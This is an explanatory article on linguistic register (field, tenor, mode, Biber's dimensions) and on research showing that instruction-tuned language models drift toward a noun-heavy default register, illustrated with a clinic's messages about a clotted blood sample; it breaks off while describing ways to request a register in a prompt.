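# Making a language model write in the register a situation calls for

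## What register is and how a target situation is described

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a kind of situation, such as a news report, a sermon or a chat between friends. People change register many times a day and learn much of this without lessons, as children do when they learn to talk differently to a best friend than to a parent. Other registers, such as those of lab reports and legal contracts, take years of schooling. The linguist T. B. W. Reid first used the term in 1956. It spread in the 1960s among linguists who wanted to distinguish how language varies with the person using it from how it varies with the purpose it is used for.

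The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register in three parts: the situation, the words and structures common in it, and the functions that link the two. Anyone who wants a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) to write in a particular register needs to understand all three, starting with the situation.

Suppose a clinic's laboratory receives a clotted blood sample. The laboratory can't analyse it, so somebody has to draw more blood and repeat the test. The clinic must tell both the doctor who ordered the test and the patient, Ms Okafor. It sends her a letter and, because letters are slow, a text message.

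> Note to the doctor: Full blood count, 3 March. EDTA sample clotted on receipt, not analysed. Platelet count from clotted specimen unreliable. Please arrange repeat venepuncture; invert tube gently 8–10 times immediately after collection.

> Letter to the patient: Dear Ms Okafor, We couldn't finish the blood test you had on 3 March, because your sample clotted in the tube. This happens from time to time, and it doesn't mean anything is wrong with you. We do need a new sample, so please call us on the number above to book a time. You don't have to fast beforehand.

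> Text message: Northgate Clinic: your blood sample from 3 March clotted, so we need to repeat the test. This happens sometimes. Please call 01632 960 001 to book.

(EDTA is the additive that should keep the blood liquid, and venepuncture means drawing blood from a vein.) The event and the request are the same in all three, but swapping any two would give an odd or useless result.

### Register and its neighbours

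Dialect and genre are related to register but distinct from it. A dialect is associated with a group of speakers, such as people from a region or social class. Ms Okafor's letter could be in Scottish or Indian English and still be a letter from a clinic to a patient. Genre, as Biber and Conrad use the word, concerns the conventional structure of a complete text. "Dear Ms Okafor" is a genre marker that occurs once because letters conventionally begin that way, whereas a register feature such as the word "you" occurs throughout the letter.

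Biber and Conrad define style features as those that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than serve a function in the situation. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for counting such features, makes a similar distinction, using "style" for the linguistic habits of individuals and groups and "register" for the forms that suit a context such as news articles or text messages. Much of the technical literature ignores the distinction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measures register variation but calls it style, and engineers often use "style" for formality, politeness and the voice of a particular novelist too. The distinction matters in practice because a clinic that asks for "our style" may want its house habits (no exclamation marks, "Ms" without a full stop), which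 hold in every text it sends, while register has to change from one text to the next.

Tone, which is narrower still, is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or subject. The letter to Ms Okafor could be warm or brisk and still be a patient letter.

Linguists disagree on these borders. Some use "register" only for specialist vocabulary, and language teachers often use it to mean formality. The linguist Martin Joos divided spoken English into five levels of formality: frozen (the Pledge of Allegiance), formal, consultative, casual and intimate. But formality alone can't separate the three clinic texts. The doctor's note drops verbs and articles, as casual writing does, and is full of technical terms, as formal writing often is, so "Make it more formal" would be a poor instruction for turning the letter into the note.

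### From field, tenor and mode to a situational profile

The linguist Michael Halliday described situations with three variables. Field is what is going on, including the activity and its subject matter. Tenor is who takes part and how they relate to one another, both in lasting roles and in roles specific to the occasion. Mode is the part language plays in the event, above all the channel, whether spoken or written, prepared or spontaneous. In the clinic, field is nearly the same across the note, the letter and the text message. The note and the letter differ in tenor, because the note goes from one professional to another and the letter goes from an institution to a layperson. The text message has the same tenor as the letter but a different mode.

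Three variables work well for a first sort, but they are coarse for writing instructions. *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres* (Biber and Conrad, 2012) looks at finer properties. For example, face-to-face conversation has two or more participants who speak directly to one another in a shared place and time, while a newspaper article has a single author writing for many readers in different places and times. It also considers the purpose of the communication, the relationship between the parties, the social characteristics of the speaker, and the production circumstances, meaning whether the words are produced in real time or can be planned and revised. Properties like these, grouped under six headings, make up a situational profile, a description of the target situation that a person could give to a writer or a model.

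| | Note to the doctor | Letter to the patient | Text message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Laboratory doctor to referring doctor | Clinic to an adult with no medical training | Clinic to the same adult |
| Relation | Colleagues who share the jargon | Institution to a layperson who depends on it and may worry | As in the letter |
| Purpose | Explain the missing result; get a usable sample | Get her to book; prevent alarm | Get her to call soon |
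| Channel | Electronic record, one entry among dozens | Printed page, which she can reread | Phone screen, about 160 characters, visible to bystanders |
| Setting | At work, between appointments | At home, some days after the test | Anywhere, within minutes |
| Subject | Clotted sample, repeat test | Clotted sample, repeat test | Clotted sample, repeat test |

The column for the letter might become this instruction: "Write on behalf of a clinic to an adult patient with no medical training, who will read this at home with nobody to ask. She should come away knowing that the test needs repeating, that the clotting is not a sign of illness, and how to book." The shorter instruction "write a patient letter" leaves the writer to guess most of this.

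A register's name is more informative when the register is narrow, because an analyst can then describe its situation and language more precisely. Biber and Conrad see no single correct level of generality. Academic prose is a register, and so are medical research articles and the methods sections of experimental medical research articles. But even a narrow register can cover different situations. Gracheva (2023) notes that the situation varies substantially across texts in a register, or even within one text. For example, the label "patient letter" covers both a letter about a clotted sample and one about a tumour, but a profile of each situation can distinguish them.

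### Why the situation comes first

Biber and Conrad's central claim is that register features are functional, meaning that they are frequent because the situation requires them. Friends walking to a restaurant say "I", "you" and "did you guys come through the plaza?" because they are together, taking turns and talking about their own lives. A news reporter has no particular reader to question and seldom any reason to mention her own feelings, so news reports contain few first- and second-person pronouns and few questions. Convention alone does not fully explain these patterns. The situation leads to the features rather than the reverse; as Biber and Conrad point out, people do not start conversations because they want to use pronouns and questions.

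They add that registers differ in how often they use particular features, and rarely in whether they use one at all. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but in very different proportions. So a writer can't turn the doctor's note into a patient letter just by adding contractions.

The clinic texts show how much has to change with the situation. The note strings nouns together ("platelet count from clotted specimen"), drops articles and auxiliary verbs, leaves technical terms unexplained and never uses "you". Its reader is a colleague who has dozens of entries to read, wants the facts fast and already knows what a platelet count is. The letter uses full sentences, contractions, "we" and "you", and a "because" clause that states a connection the doctor would infer. The text message keeps "your" and "we" but uses short sentences, and it opens with the sender's name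 because the patient may not recognize the number.

The content differs too. Only the note gives the type of tube, the warning about platelets and the advice on inverting the tube, which the doctor can act on but Ms Okafor can't. Only the letter mentions fasting. The letter and the text message reassure her, but the same words would be faintly insulting in the doctor's note. All three share only the facts that the sample of 3 March clotted and that the test must be repeated.

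### Biber's 1988 analysis

Showing that a linguistic feature is "frequent" requires counting it, and in 1988 Douglas Biber counted such features in English on a large scale. His method, multi-dimensional analysis, is still the usual way to measure register, and researchers now also use it to compare human writing with language model output.

According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, he first drew texts from the LOB corpus, which has about 500 written texts in 15 categories, and the London-Lund corpus, which has 87 spoken texts. He added personal and professional letters. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) lists six spoken registers for London-Lund. Together, the 15 written categories, six spoken registers and two kinds of letters make 23 registers.

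A program then counted 67 lexical and grammatical features, called the Biber features, in every text. They include past-tense verbs, contractions, passives, first-person pronouns, relative clauses and hedges, and few of them have anything to do with topic.

Sixty-seven counts are hard to interpret, so Biber next used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together from text to text. Each group becomes a factor, and every feature gets a loading on it. The loading is close to 1 if the feature moves with the factor, close to −1 if it moves against it, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. On Biber's first factor, private verbs (verbs of thought and feeling, such as "think") load at 0.96, contractions at 0.90, second-person pronouns at 0.86, prepositions at −0.54 and nouns at −0.80. Texts rich in the features with positive loadings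 are poor in nouns and prepositions, and vice versa. Analysts ignore weak loadings. Lancaster University's *Multidimensional analysis instructions*, written for a tool that reruns the procedure, set the cut-off at 0.35 in either direction.

Biber had to name the factors himself, by judging what the features in each group have in common. Pronouns, questions and contractions suggest people interacting in real time, while nouns, long words and varied vocabulary suggest dense information that somebody has edited, so he called the first factor "involved versus informational production". A factor interpreted this way is called a dimension. The analysis produced seven factors, but the last few are based on few features, and most later work uses six.

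| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Registers with high scores | Registers with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved v. informational | Private verbs, contractions, "I" and "you" | Telephone and face-to-face conversation | Official documents, academic prose |
| 2. Narrative v. non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns | Romance and other fiction | Broadcasts, official documents |
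| 3. Explicit v. situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | Official documents, professional letters | Broadcasts, telephone conversation |
| 4. Overt persuasion | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if" clauses | Professional letters, editorials | Broadcasts, press reviews |
| 5. Abstract v. non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | Academic prose, official documents | Telephone conversation, romance fiction |
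| 6. On-line elaboration of information | "That" clauses, demonstratives | Prepared and spontaneous speeches | Registers with carefully integrated information |

Milička and colleagues reverse the poles of Dimension 3, making situation-dependent reference the positive one. A plus or minus sign can therefore mislead readers comparing studies unless they check which pole is positive.

### Computing a dimension score

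A dimension score gives one text's position on one of these scales. The raw frequencies won't do, because nouns are so common that they would swamp everything else. The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* sets out the remedy. For each feature, take the text's frequency, subtract the average frequency across the reference corpus and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely texts spread around that average:

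standardised frequency = (frequency − corpus mean) ÷ standard deviation

A value of +1 now means one standard deviation above average, whether the feature is nouns or contractions. Then:

dimension score = sum for the features with positive loadings − sum for the features with negative loadings

Biber counted each feature towards only the dimension where its loading was largest. He used the loadings to choose which features to include and with what sign, but not to weight the sum.

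Suppose the clinic pools a year of its patient letters and, separately, a year of its notes to doctors, then scores each set on a shortened version of Dimension 1 with four features. The frequencies below, per 1,000 words, are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Feature | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Letters | Standardised | Notes | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 14 | 20 | 34 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
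| Second-person pronouns (+) | 10 | 15 | 40 | +2.0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 160 | −0.5 | 280 | +2.5 |
| Prepositions (−) | 110 | 25 | 85 | −1.0 | 120 | +0.4 |

The letters score (1.0 + 2.0) − (−0.5 − 1.0) = 4.5. The notes score (−0.7 − 0.6) − (2.5 + 0.4) = −4.2. Having fewer nouns than average raises the letters' score, just as having more "you" does. A text with an average frequency of every feature would score 0.

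The range is much wider with the full set of features. In the chart that Biber and Egbert reproduce from the 1988 study, face-to-face conversation averages about 35 on Dimension 1, personal letters about 20, and academic prose and press reportage about −15. Register membership accounts for 84.3 percent of the variation in these scores, a very strong result for a measure that doesn't take topic into account. Professional letters fall between 0 and −5, more than 20 points below personal ones. Both are letters, so the medium can't be the whole cause. Purpose and the relationship between writer and reader matter too, and a request for "a letter" specifies neither.

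The clinic's text message is hard to score reliably because it has only 26 words, so one contraction more or less changes the frequency a great deal. For short passages, Alkiek and colleagues, whose software extends Biber's list to 96 features, instead record only whether a feature is present in each stretch of, say, 100 words or word fragments. If it appears in two stretches out of five, the value is 0.4. This makes the values more stable for a long thread of messages but does little for a single one. The corpora in the 1988 study also predate text messaging, so the study provides no average for text messages to aim at.

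The dimensions depend partly on the texts analyzed. When Alkiek and colleagues ran a related technique on web registers such as discussion forums and encyclopedia articles, the involved-informational contrast reappeared, but as the second component, while the first mixed narration with personal stance. Biber and Egbert find that two dimensions recur in nearly every study, across subject areas and in languages as different as Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. One contrasts speech-like, clause-heavy language with noun-heavy writing, and the other concerns narrative. These two look solid, but the other four, though a good description of the English Biber sampled, are less certain to apply to other texts.

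### Two hard cases

A writer in German must specify social relations that English can leave vague, since English uses "you" for a child, a friend and a judge. A letter asking the patient to call must use either "Bitte rufen Sie uns an", with the polite pronoun Sie, or "Ruf uns bitte an", with the familiar verb form that goes with du. The choice affects every verb and possessive addressed to the reader. An adult patient is addressed as Sie and a nine-year-old as du, but a letter about the nine-year-old goes to the parents and uses Sie. The writer can avoid the choice for a sentence or two with impersonal constructions, but the letter then sounds like a public notice.

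In Japanese and Korean, verb endings mark how politely the writer treats the reader, and separate honorific forms mark respect for the person the sentence is about. In Korean, for example, the ending -seumnida expresses formal politeness towards the reader, while -si- inside the verb shows respect for its subject. Someone writing a note from the laboratory to the referring doctor about an elderly patient therefore has to decide how polite to be to the doctor and how much respect to show the patient, and the two levels can differ. For such languages, the "relation" entry in the profile must be filled in, because the writer has to choose a form even if the profile doesn't specify one.

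Measures of register also have to fit the language. A count of second-person pronouns designed for English would treat German *du* and *Sie* alike and miss the difference a German reader notices first. The Czech analysis that Milička and colleagues use has 137 features and eight dimensions of its own, one of which concerns how much a text encodes its addressee.

The other hard case is a text with two audiences. Many clinics copy the doctor's note to the patient or post it online for her. The doctor wants "EDTA sample clotted on receipt", but the patient won't understand that phrase and it may frighten her. The features of the two registers serve conflicting functions, so no average of the two will suit both readers. Explaining each term in passing helps Ms Okafor but slows the doctor down. Splitting the text often works better, with two plain sentences to the patient first and then the technical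 lines under a heading for the clinician. This fits Gracheva's point that situations can vary within a text, since each part can have its own profile. However, a single dimension score for the whole text would fall somewhere in the middle and describe neither part.

### What a language model is asked to do

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Please call us to book your", a model might put most of the probability on "appointment", some on "slot", and almost none on "venepuncture". After three lines of laboratory shorthand, the probabilities would be different. The register of the earlier text influences the next word because all the preceding words help set these probabilities.

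A base model has had only this training in prediction. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and give answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Milička and colleagues gave both kinds of model the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. The base models, among them OpenAI's davinci-002 and the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, continued the text. The instruction-tuned models, which included versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini that newer ones have since replaced, tended to answer questions in the passage, summarise it or rate it, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to continue in the same manner and style. The natural way to convey a situation to a base model is therefore to supply the text that would come before, such as a letterhead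 and "Dear Ms Okafor". With an instruction-tuned model, a person can also state the profile directly.

Janicijevic (2026), in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, reports a useful distinction from the computational linguist Shlomo Argamon: register analysis classifies the variety a text belongs to, and register synthesis generates text in a target variety. Biber's method is analysis. The clinic needs synthesis, and the task has a compact statement as a conditional probability:

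P(text | content, situation)

That is, the model should favour texts that are likely given what the clinic has to say and the situation in which it says it. Conditioning means making the output depend on such a target, whether through the prompt or through training. The formula makes the two inputs look more separate than they are. "The sample clotted, repeat the test" is clearly content, but the reassurance in Ms Okafor's letter and the tube-handling advice in the doctor's note are there because of the situation.

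## The register models write in when none is requested

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic types "Tell Ms Okafor we need to repeat her blood test" into a chatbot, and adds nothing about who she is or how the message will reach her. The model still has to write in some register. The one it produces when the prompt doesn't ask for any is its default register. Here is an invented example, built from habits that several research teams have measured:

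> Dear Ms Okafor, We are reaching out regarding your recent blood test. Due to clotting of the sample, completion of the analysis was not possible, necessitating a repeat collection. Please contact the clinic at your earliest convenience, ensuring timely and accurate results.

The grammar and facts are correct, but few nurses would write it. It has no date, no phone number and no statement that she isn't ill.

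Some registers require a larger change from the model's default than others, whatever method is used. A doctor's note, written in fragments and abbreviations, is very different from the default, while a formal letter from a bank may need hardly any change.

The largest studies measured the default register indirectly. They gave models a human text, asked for more of the same, and measured how far the result differed from the original. If a model's writing differs in the same direction whether the text is a news story or a screenplay, that direction is a good clue to its default.

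### Continuing a human text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and TV and film scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's continuation with the human author's second chunk. This controlled for author, topic and register.

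They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts that all six had continued. A program counted 66 features from Biber's list in every chunk. They used a second collection, with 9,615 usable texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, to check whether the results carried over to other material.

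The table gives GPT-4o's rates for five features, with examples from the clinic.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Your sample clotted, making a new test necessary." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the sample clotted is no cause for alarm." | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | "completion of the analysis" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "timely and accurate" | 1.9 |
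| Agentless passive | "The sample was not analysed." | about 0.5 |

The other tuned models differed from people in much the same way. The tuned models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates on these features and on the passive. The 70-billion-parameter models mostly showed the same patterns as the smaller ones.

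Vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are normal in a novel but stand out in a newspaper or a TV script. Their overuse is therefore a problem of register as much as of word choice.

The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from its Biber features alone. With seven possible sources, it was right 66 percent of the time, against 14 percent for random guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, and it labeled only 4.2 percent of model texts as human. A simpler classifier, which separated human texts from those of one model at a time, was only about 75 percent accurate on the Llama base models and far more accurate on the tuned ones. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts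 by the older GPT-3.5, so the exact mix of features depends on the model and on what it is writing.

### Drift in English and Czech

Milička and colleagues used the same kind of continuation task with 16 models but scored the results on whole dimensions. Their English texts came from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British writing, and their Czech texts came from the Koditex corpus.

Human texts drift too. In the English corpus the second part of a text scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 (involved versus informational) than the first part. A fair measure has to allow for that, so the researchers calculated, for each dimension:

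normalised shift = average difference between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human parts

To get a single figure for a model, they squared its normalised shifts, added them up and took the square root.

In English, most models moved the text towards informational production, explicit reference and non-abstract style. Narrative and on-line elaboration barely changed. Explicit reference was the most problematic dimension, with many models shifting very strongly towards it. This fits the feature counts of Reinhart and colleagues, since nominalisations mark explicit reference and passives mark abstract style. It also suggests that the default register resembles a research article in its nouns but uses fewer passives.

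The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing overall, and its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, which clustered around −30 on Dimension 1, far below even the average for academic prose. When asked to continue a memoir about learning to hope, GPT-4.5 exaggerated the original's style with strings of adjectives such as "brave, grounding, life-giving".

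A model's default register also depends on its system prompt, the text the operator places ahead of every conversation. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with a short request to continue the text and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. In English, the long prompt shifted every type of text by a similar, large amount, and the results were closer to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to those of the same model with the short prompt. The clinic could therefore get different default registers from the same model in a chat app and through a programming interface.

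Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, had no systematic effect on register, so raising it is not a reliable way to get a different one. Most models wrote in much the same register at 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, as at 1, where it samples in proportion to the model's probabilities. There were exceptions, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode, which did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0.

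The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best result, from Claude 3 Opus, was an overall figure of nearly 40, only slightly below the worst results in English. Part of that gap may come from how the figure is calculated, because the Czech figure sums eight dimensions instead of six and the human baseline was steadier. But some models, including DeepSeek-V3, missed on all eight dimensions, while no model missed on every dimension in English. The typical Czech continuation stuck more to one topic, sounded more factual, and had fewer forms that address the reader. That last change is probably the most damaging in a letter to a patient. It is hard to say whether tuning caused the shifts in Czech, because the base models mostly failed to produce usable Czech.

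### Imitation or a grasp of the situation

A continuation task gives the model 500 words in the register it is supposed to produce. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that the model then only has to continue a pattern, so the task provides little evidence about whether it can infer a register from a situation.

The objection holds for the successes, since Llama 3.1's good score in English doesn't show that it could write to Ms Okafor from a situational profile. The objection is weaker against the failures, because a model that drifts from the register of a long sample has had more help than most users give. When Nieth and colleagues described only the situation, seven open instruction-tuned models still overused participial clauses and nominalisations in nearly every case.

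The comparison between base and tuned models depends more on the choice of task. Base models are trained to continue text, but for tuned models this is an unusual request. Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these models tend not to follow instructions. Tuned models drift under both kinds of test, but the evidence that base models write more like people comes from text continuation, the task that suits them best.

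### Less variety in newer models

A register can also be too narrow. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models on the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. The older models were base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were instruction-tuned (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o). Each model received a headline and the first three words of the paragraph.

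The researchers then parsed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar that identifies each construction in a sentence and the grammatical type of each word. They measured variety with the Shannon index, which ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of constructions that belong to type i. A writer who used four constructions equally often would score 1.39. A writer who used one of them 85 percent of the time and the other three 5 percent each would score 0.59.

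The journalists scored about the same in 2023 and 2025, and higher than every model on syntactic variety. The newer models scored lower than the older ones on syntax, and the drop was larger on word types, where the 2023 models had scored higher than the journalists. The newer models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o used very few quotations, which is unusual for a news story.

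Sentence length changed most visibly. About a third of the journalists' sentences in 2025 had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1 to 4 percent of the newer models' sentences. Fragments made up 12 percent of the human sentences and 2 percent of the models'. A model that writes this way would have difficulty producing the clinic's note and its text message.

Gude and colleagues show that, under the conditions they tested, the tuned models of 2024 wrote more uniformly than the base models of 2023. They don't establish how much of this is due to tuning, because the models also differed in age and prompt. The newer models were told to write as professional journalists and to produce one paragraph of several sentences, and the latter instruction alone would discourage fragments.

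### Where the default comes from

Pretraining text alone is unlikely to explain the default register, since base models learn from the same text and write more like people. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes this. He counted 24 surface markers, such as headers, bullet points and "delve into", in the output of base and tuned versions of four models, and compared their rates with those in large collections of human text. The base and tuned versions did not differ significantly for any of the four models.

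The test was weak, though. Three of the four tuned models had higher average rates than their base versions, one by a factor of 13, and a single marker in that model ran at about 2,000 times its normal rate. Averages this skewed can hide a real difference. Mahapatra's explanation is more useful than his test. In his account, training text contains every sort of writing, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain things, so the models draw on the expository part of what they learned. That would explain headers and lists in answers to questions, but not why tuned models add nominalisations to a film script.

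Tuning usually has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. Preference training then adjusts the model using ratings from people or from a scoring program called a reward model. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Researchers can tell the stages apart only if the developer publishes the model after each one, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the line of models built for step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4 percent. In the line built for general instructions, the losses were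 38 and 23 percent. The reasoning line had learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the general line had learned from a broader mix. The researchers attribute the difference more to this kind of variation in the data than to the training method. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93 percent of its diversity.

The effect of each training stage may also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a story-writing task, fine-tuning narrowed the choice of next tokens more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but less than DPO did in the 13-billion-parameter version.

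Both results concern variety, which is only indirect evidence about register. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it measures form as well as content. In two published training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, models developed characteristic ways of opening, closing and laying out an answer during fine-tuning. Preference training then strengthened some of these differences between models and weakened others.

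Preference training may also contribute to the default register. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. They also showed raters pairs of abstracts that differed in how many words like "nuanced" they contained. The raters, recruited in Africa and Southeast Asia to resemble the workforce that companies often hire for this job, chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. Training on very many ratings could turn this small preference into a strong habit.

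Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found something similar in the scoring programs. They studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people. Three of five reward models usually scored an answer higher with the construction in that order than in reverse, even where the context didn't call for it. A fourth weakly favored the same order, and the fifth favored the reverse. Fine-tuning and preference training both tended to make open models use the construction more.

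Synthetic data, or training text written by other models, is a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Milička and colleagues note that davinci-002, which did well on explicit reference, was the last model in their set from before such data became common. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that when GPT-2, a small and old model, was repeatedly trained on its own output, surface markers became more common and complex syntax became rarer. The pattern disappeared with fresh human text at each round. However, few developers train models in such a closed loop. Nieth and colleagues found that the Qwen models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, were among the closest to human writing, as was Apertus, which was not trained this way.

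Model family explains some of the rest. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier mixed up models from the same family with each other, while Milička and colleagues found that models from one company usually didn't group together. Both findings could be true if each developer's tuning changes from release to release.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the default register in English comes mainly from tuning, through both the choice of fine-tuning data and what raters prefer and how reward models score text. How much each contributes probably varies by model.

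### Is one register good enough for an assistant?

Perhaps none of this needs fixing. People ask assistants for explanations, which suit an informational register, and a steady manner is easy to get used to. Judges also seem to favor the results. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of people) chose the tuned Olmo models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the tuned stories were far more alike.

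That defence works when somebody asks the chatbot why blood clots, but not for the experiments above, where the models drifted despite explicit instructions to match another register. A judge's approval also doesn't show that a text suits its reader. Peng and colleagues asked two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, to compare answers with and without the rejected "X". Both preferred the answers that kept it, Claude clearly and GPT slightly, and neither preference was weaker when nothing in the context had raised X.

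"This is not a sign of illness but a problem with the tube" suits Ms Okafor's letter, because she may well be worried, but the note to the doctor doesn't need to rule out illness when nobody has suggested it. Of the 307 uses of this construction that Peng and colleagues classified in model answers, 52.8 percent were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of the 33 human uses. The human sample is small, and a model did the first round of labelling, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the default merely reflects what assistants are for.

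The default register also causes more problems for inexperienced writers. Reinhart and colleagues argue that a writer who knows a genre will notice the mismatch and revise, while a learner may not. For example, a new receptionist might think "necessitating a repeat collection" is the proper way to write to patients, whereas an experienced nurse would rewrite it immediately.

### Models released in 2026

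Parts of the pattern persist in newer models, though the evidence is more limited. Peng and colleagues recently compared models with people, but only on one construction in one language. Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 279 open-ended prompts, but compared them only with one another, not with human texts.

Qiu and colleagues' similarity score is 1 when answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 when they differ as much as a random pair of answers. Models scored 0.72 on the mix of parts of speech, so their grammar is fairly similar, but only 0.12 on how they open an answer and 0.10 on how they close it. Between 2024 and 2026, in five families of open models, answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different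 models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Each model's default register seems to be getting more consistent and more distinct from other models', so a prompt that corrects one model's habits may need changes for another. Qiu and colleagues used only small or cheap models, and warn that larger commercial ones may behave differently.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does include human texts. It had models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, write as particular people. The models named fewer people, places and dates than the human writers, much as the newer models in Gude and colleagues' study had avoided specifics. But their vocabulary was more varied, so narrow word choice isn't a fixed part of the default. DeepSeek V4-Flash also came fairly close to people in sentence length and in how deeply its sentences nested. When the prompt gave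 only demographic details, the models used very few names and more strings of nouns. With a fuller description of the person, they used a moderate number of names.

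## Asking for a register in the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's register is to ask for a different one. This works because the model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a prompt that reads like the lead-up to a patient letter makes the wording typical of patient letters more likely.

Suppose a model knew only two registers, laboratory notes and patient letters. The probability of its next word would then be a weighted average:

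P(word | prompt) = P(note | prompt) × P(word | note) + P(letter | prompt) × P(word | letter)

Suppose the word "venepuncture" has a probability of 0.2 after "Please arrange a repeat" in a note, and 0.001 in a letter. If the prompt leaves both registers equally likely, the word's overall probability is about 0.1. If the prompt makes a letter 95 percent likely, the probability falls to about 0.011. These numbers are invented, but prompts shift a real model's probabilities in this way, even though the model doesn't store a list of registers with weights.

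The words a model has already written also affect the register of what it writes next. Opening with "We are reaching out regarding" makes a stiff second sentence more likely, while opening with "We couldn't finish" makes a plain one more likely. Tuning has also made the default register more likely, so a vague request may not change the register much.

### Four ways to state the target

A prompt can name the register with a label:

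> Write to Ms Okafor about her clotted blood sample from 3 March. Use a friendly, professional tone.

This doesn't specify what she knows about blood tests, whether she'll read the message on paper or on a phone, whether she needs reassurance or what she should do next. The label is vague too. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's Professional preset as formal and polished, yet its own sample answer about a rainy day begins, "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". Labels work better when they name a narrow register with settled conventions, such as "appointment reminder by text message".

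A prompt can instead describe the situation:

> Ms Okafor had a blood test at our clinic on 3 March. The sample clotted, so we need another. Write the letter we'll post to her. She has no medical training, may fear that something is wrong, and will read it at home with nobody to ask. Clotting isn't a sign of illness. She can book on 01632 960 001.

The model now has the content and the reasons for it, but it must still choose wording that suits them. Even when told that the reader is a worried layperson, it may write "necessitating a repeat collection", because it uses its default register wherever the description doesn't specify the wording. It also can't infer the clinic's house style.

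A list of features addresses the wording directly:

> Write to Ms Okafor about her clotted sample. Use "we", "you" and contractions. Keep sentences under 20 words. Avoid nouns made from verbs, such as "completion", and don't end sentences with an "-ing" clause.

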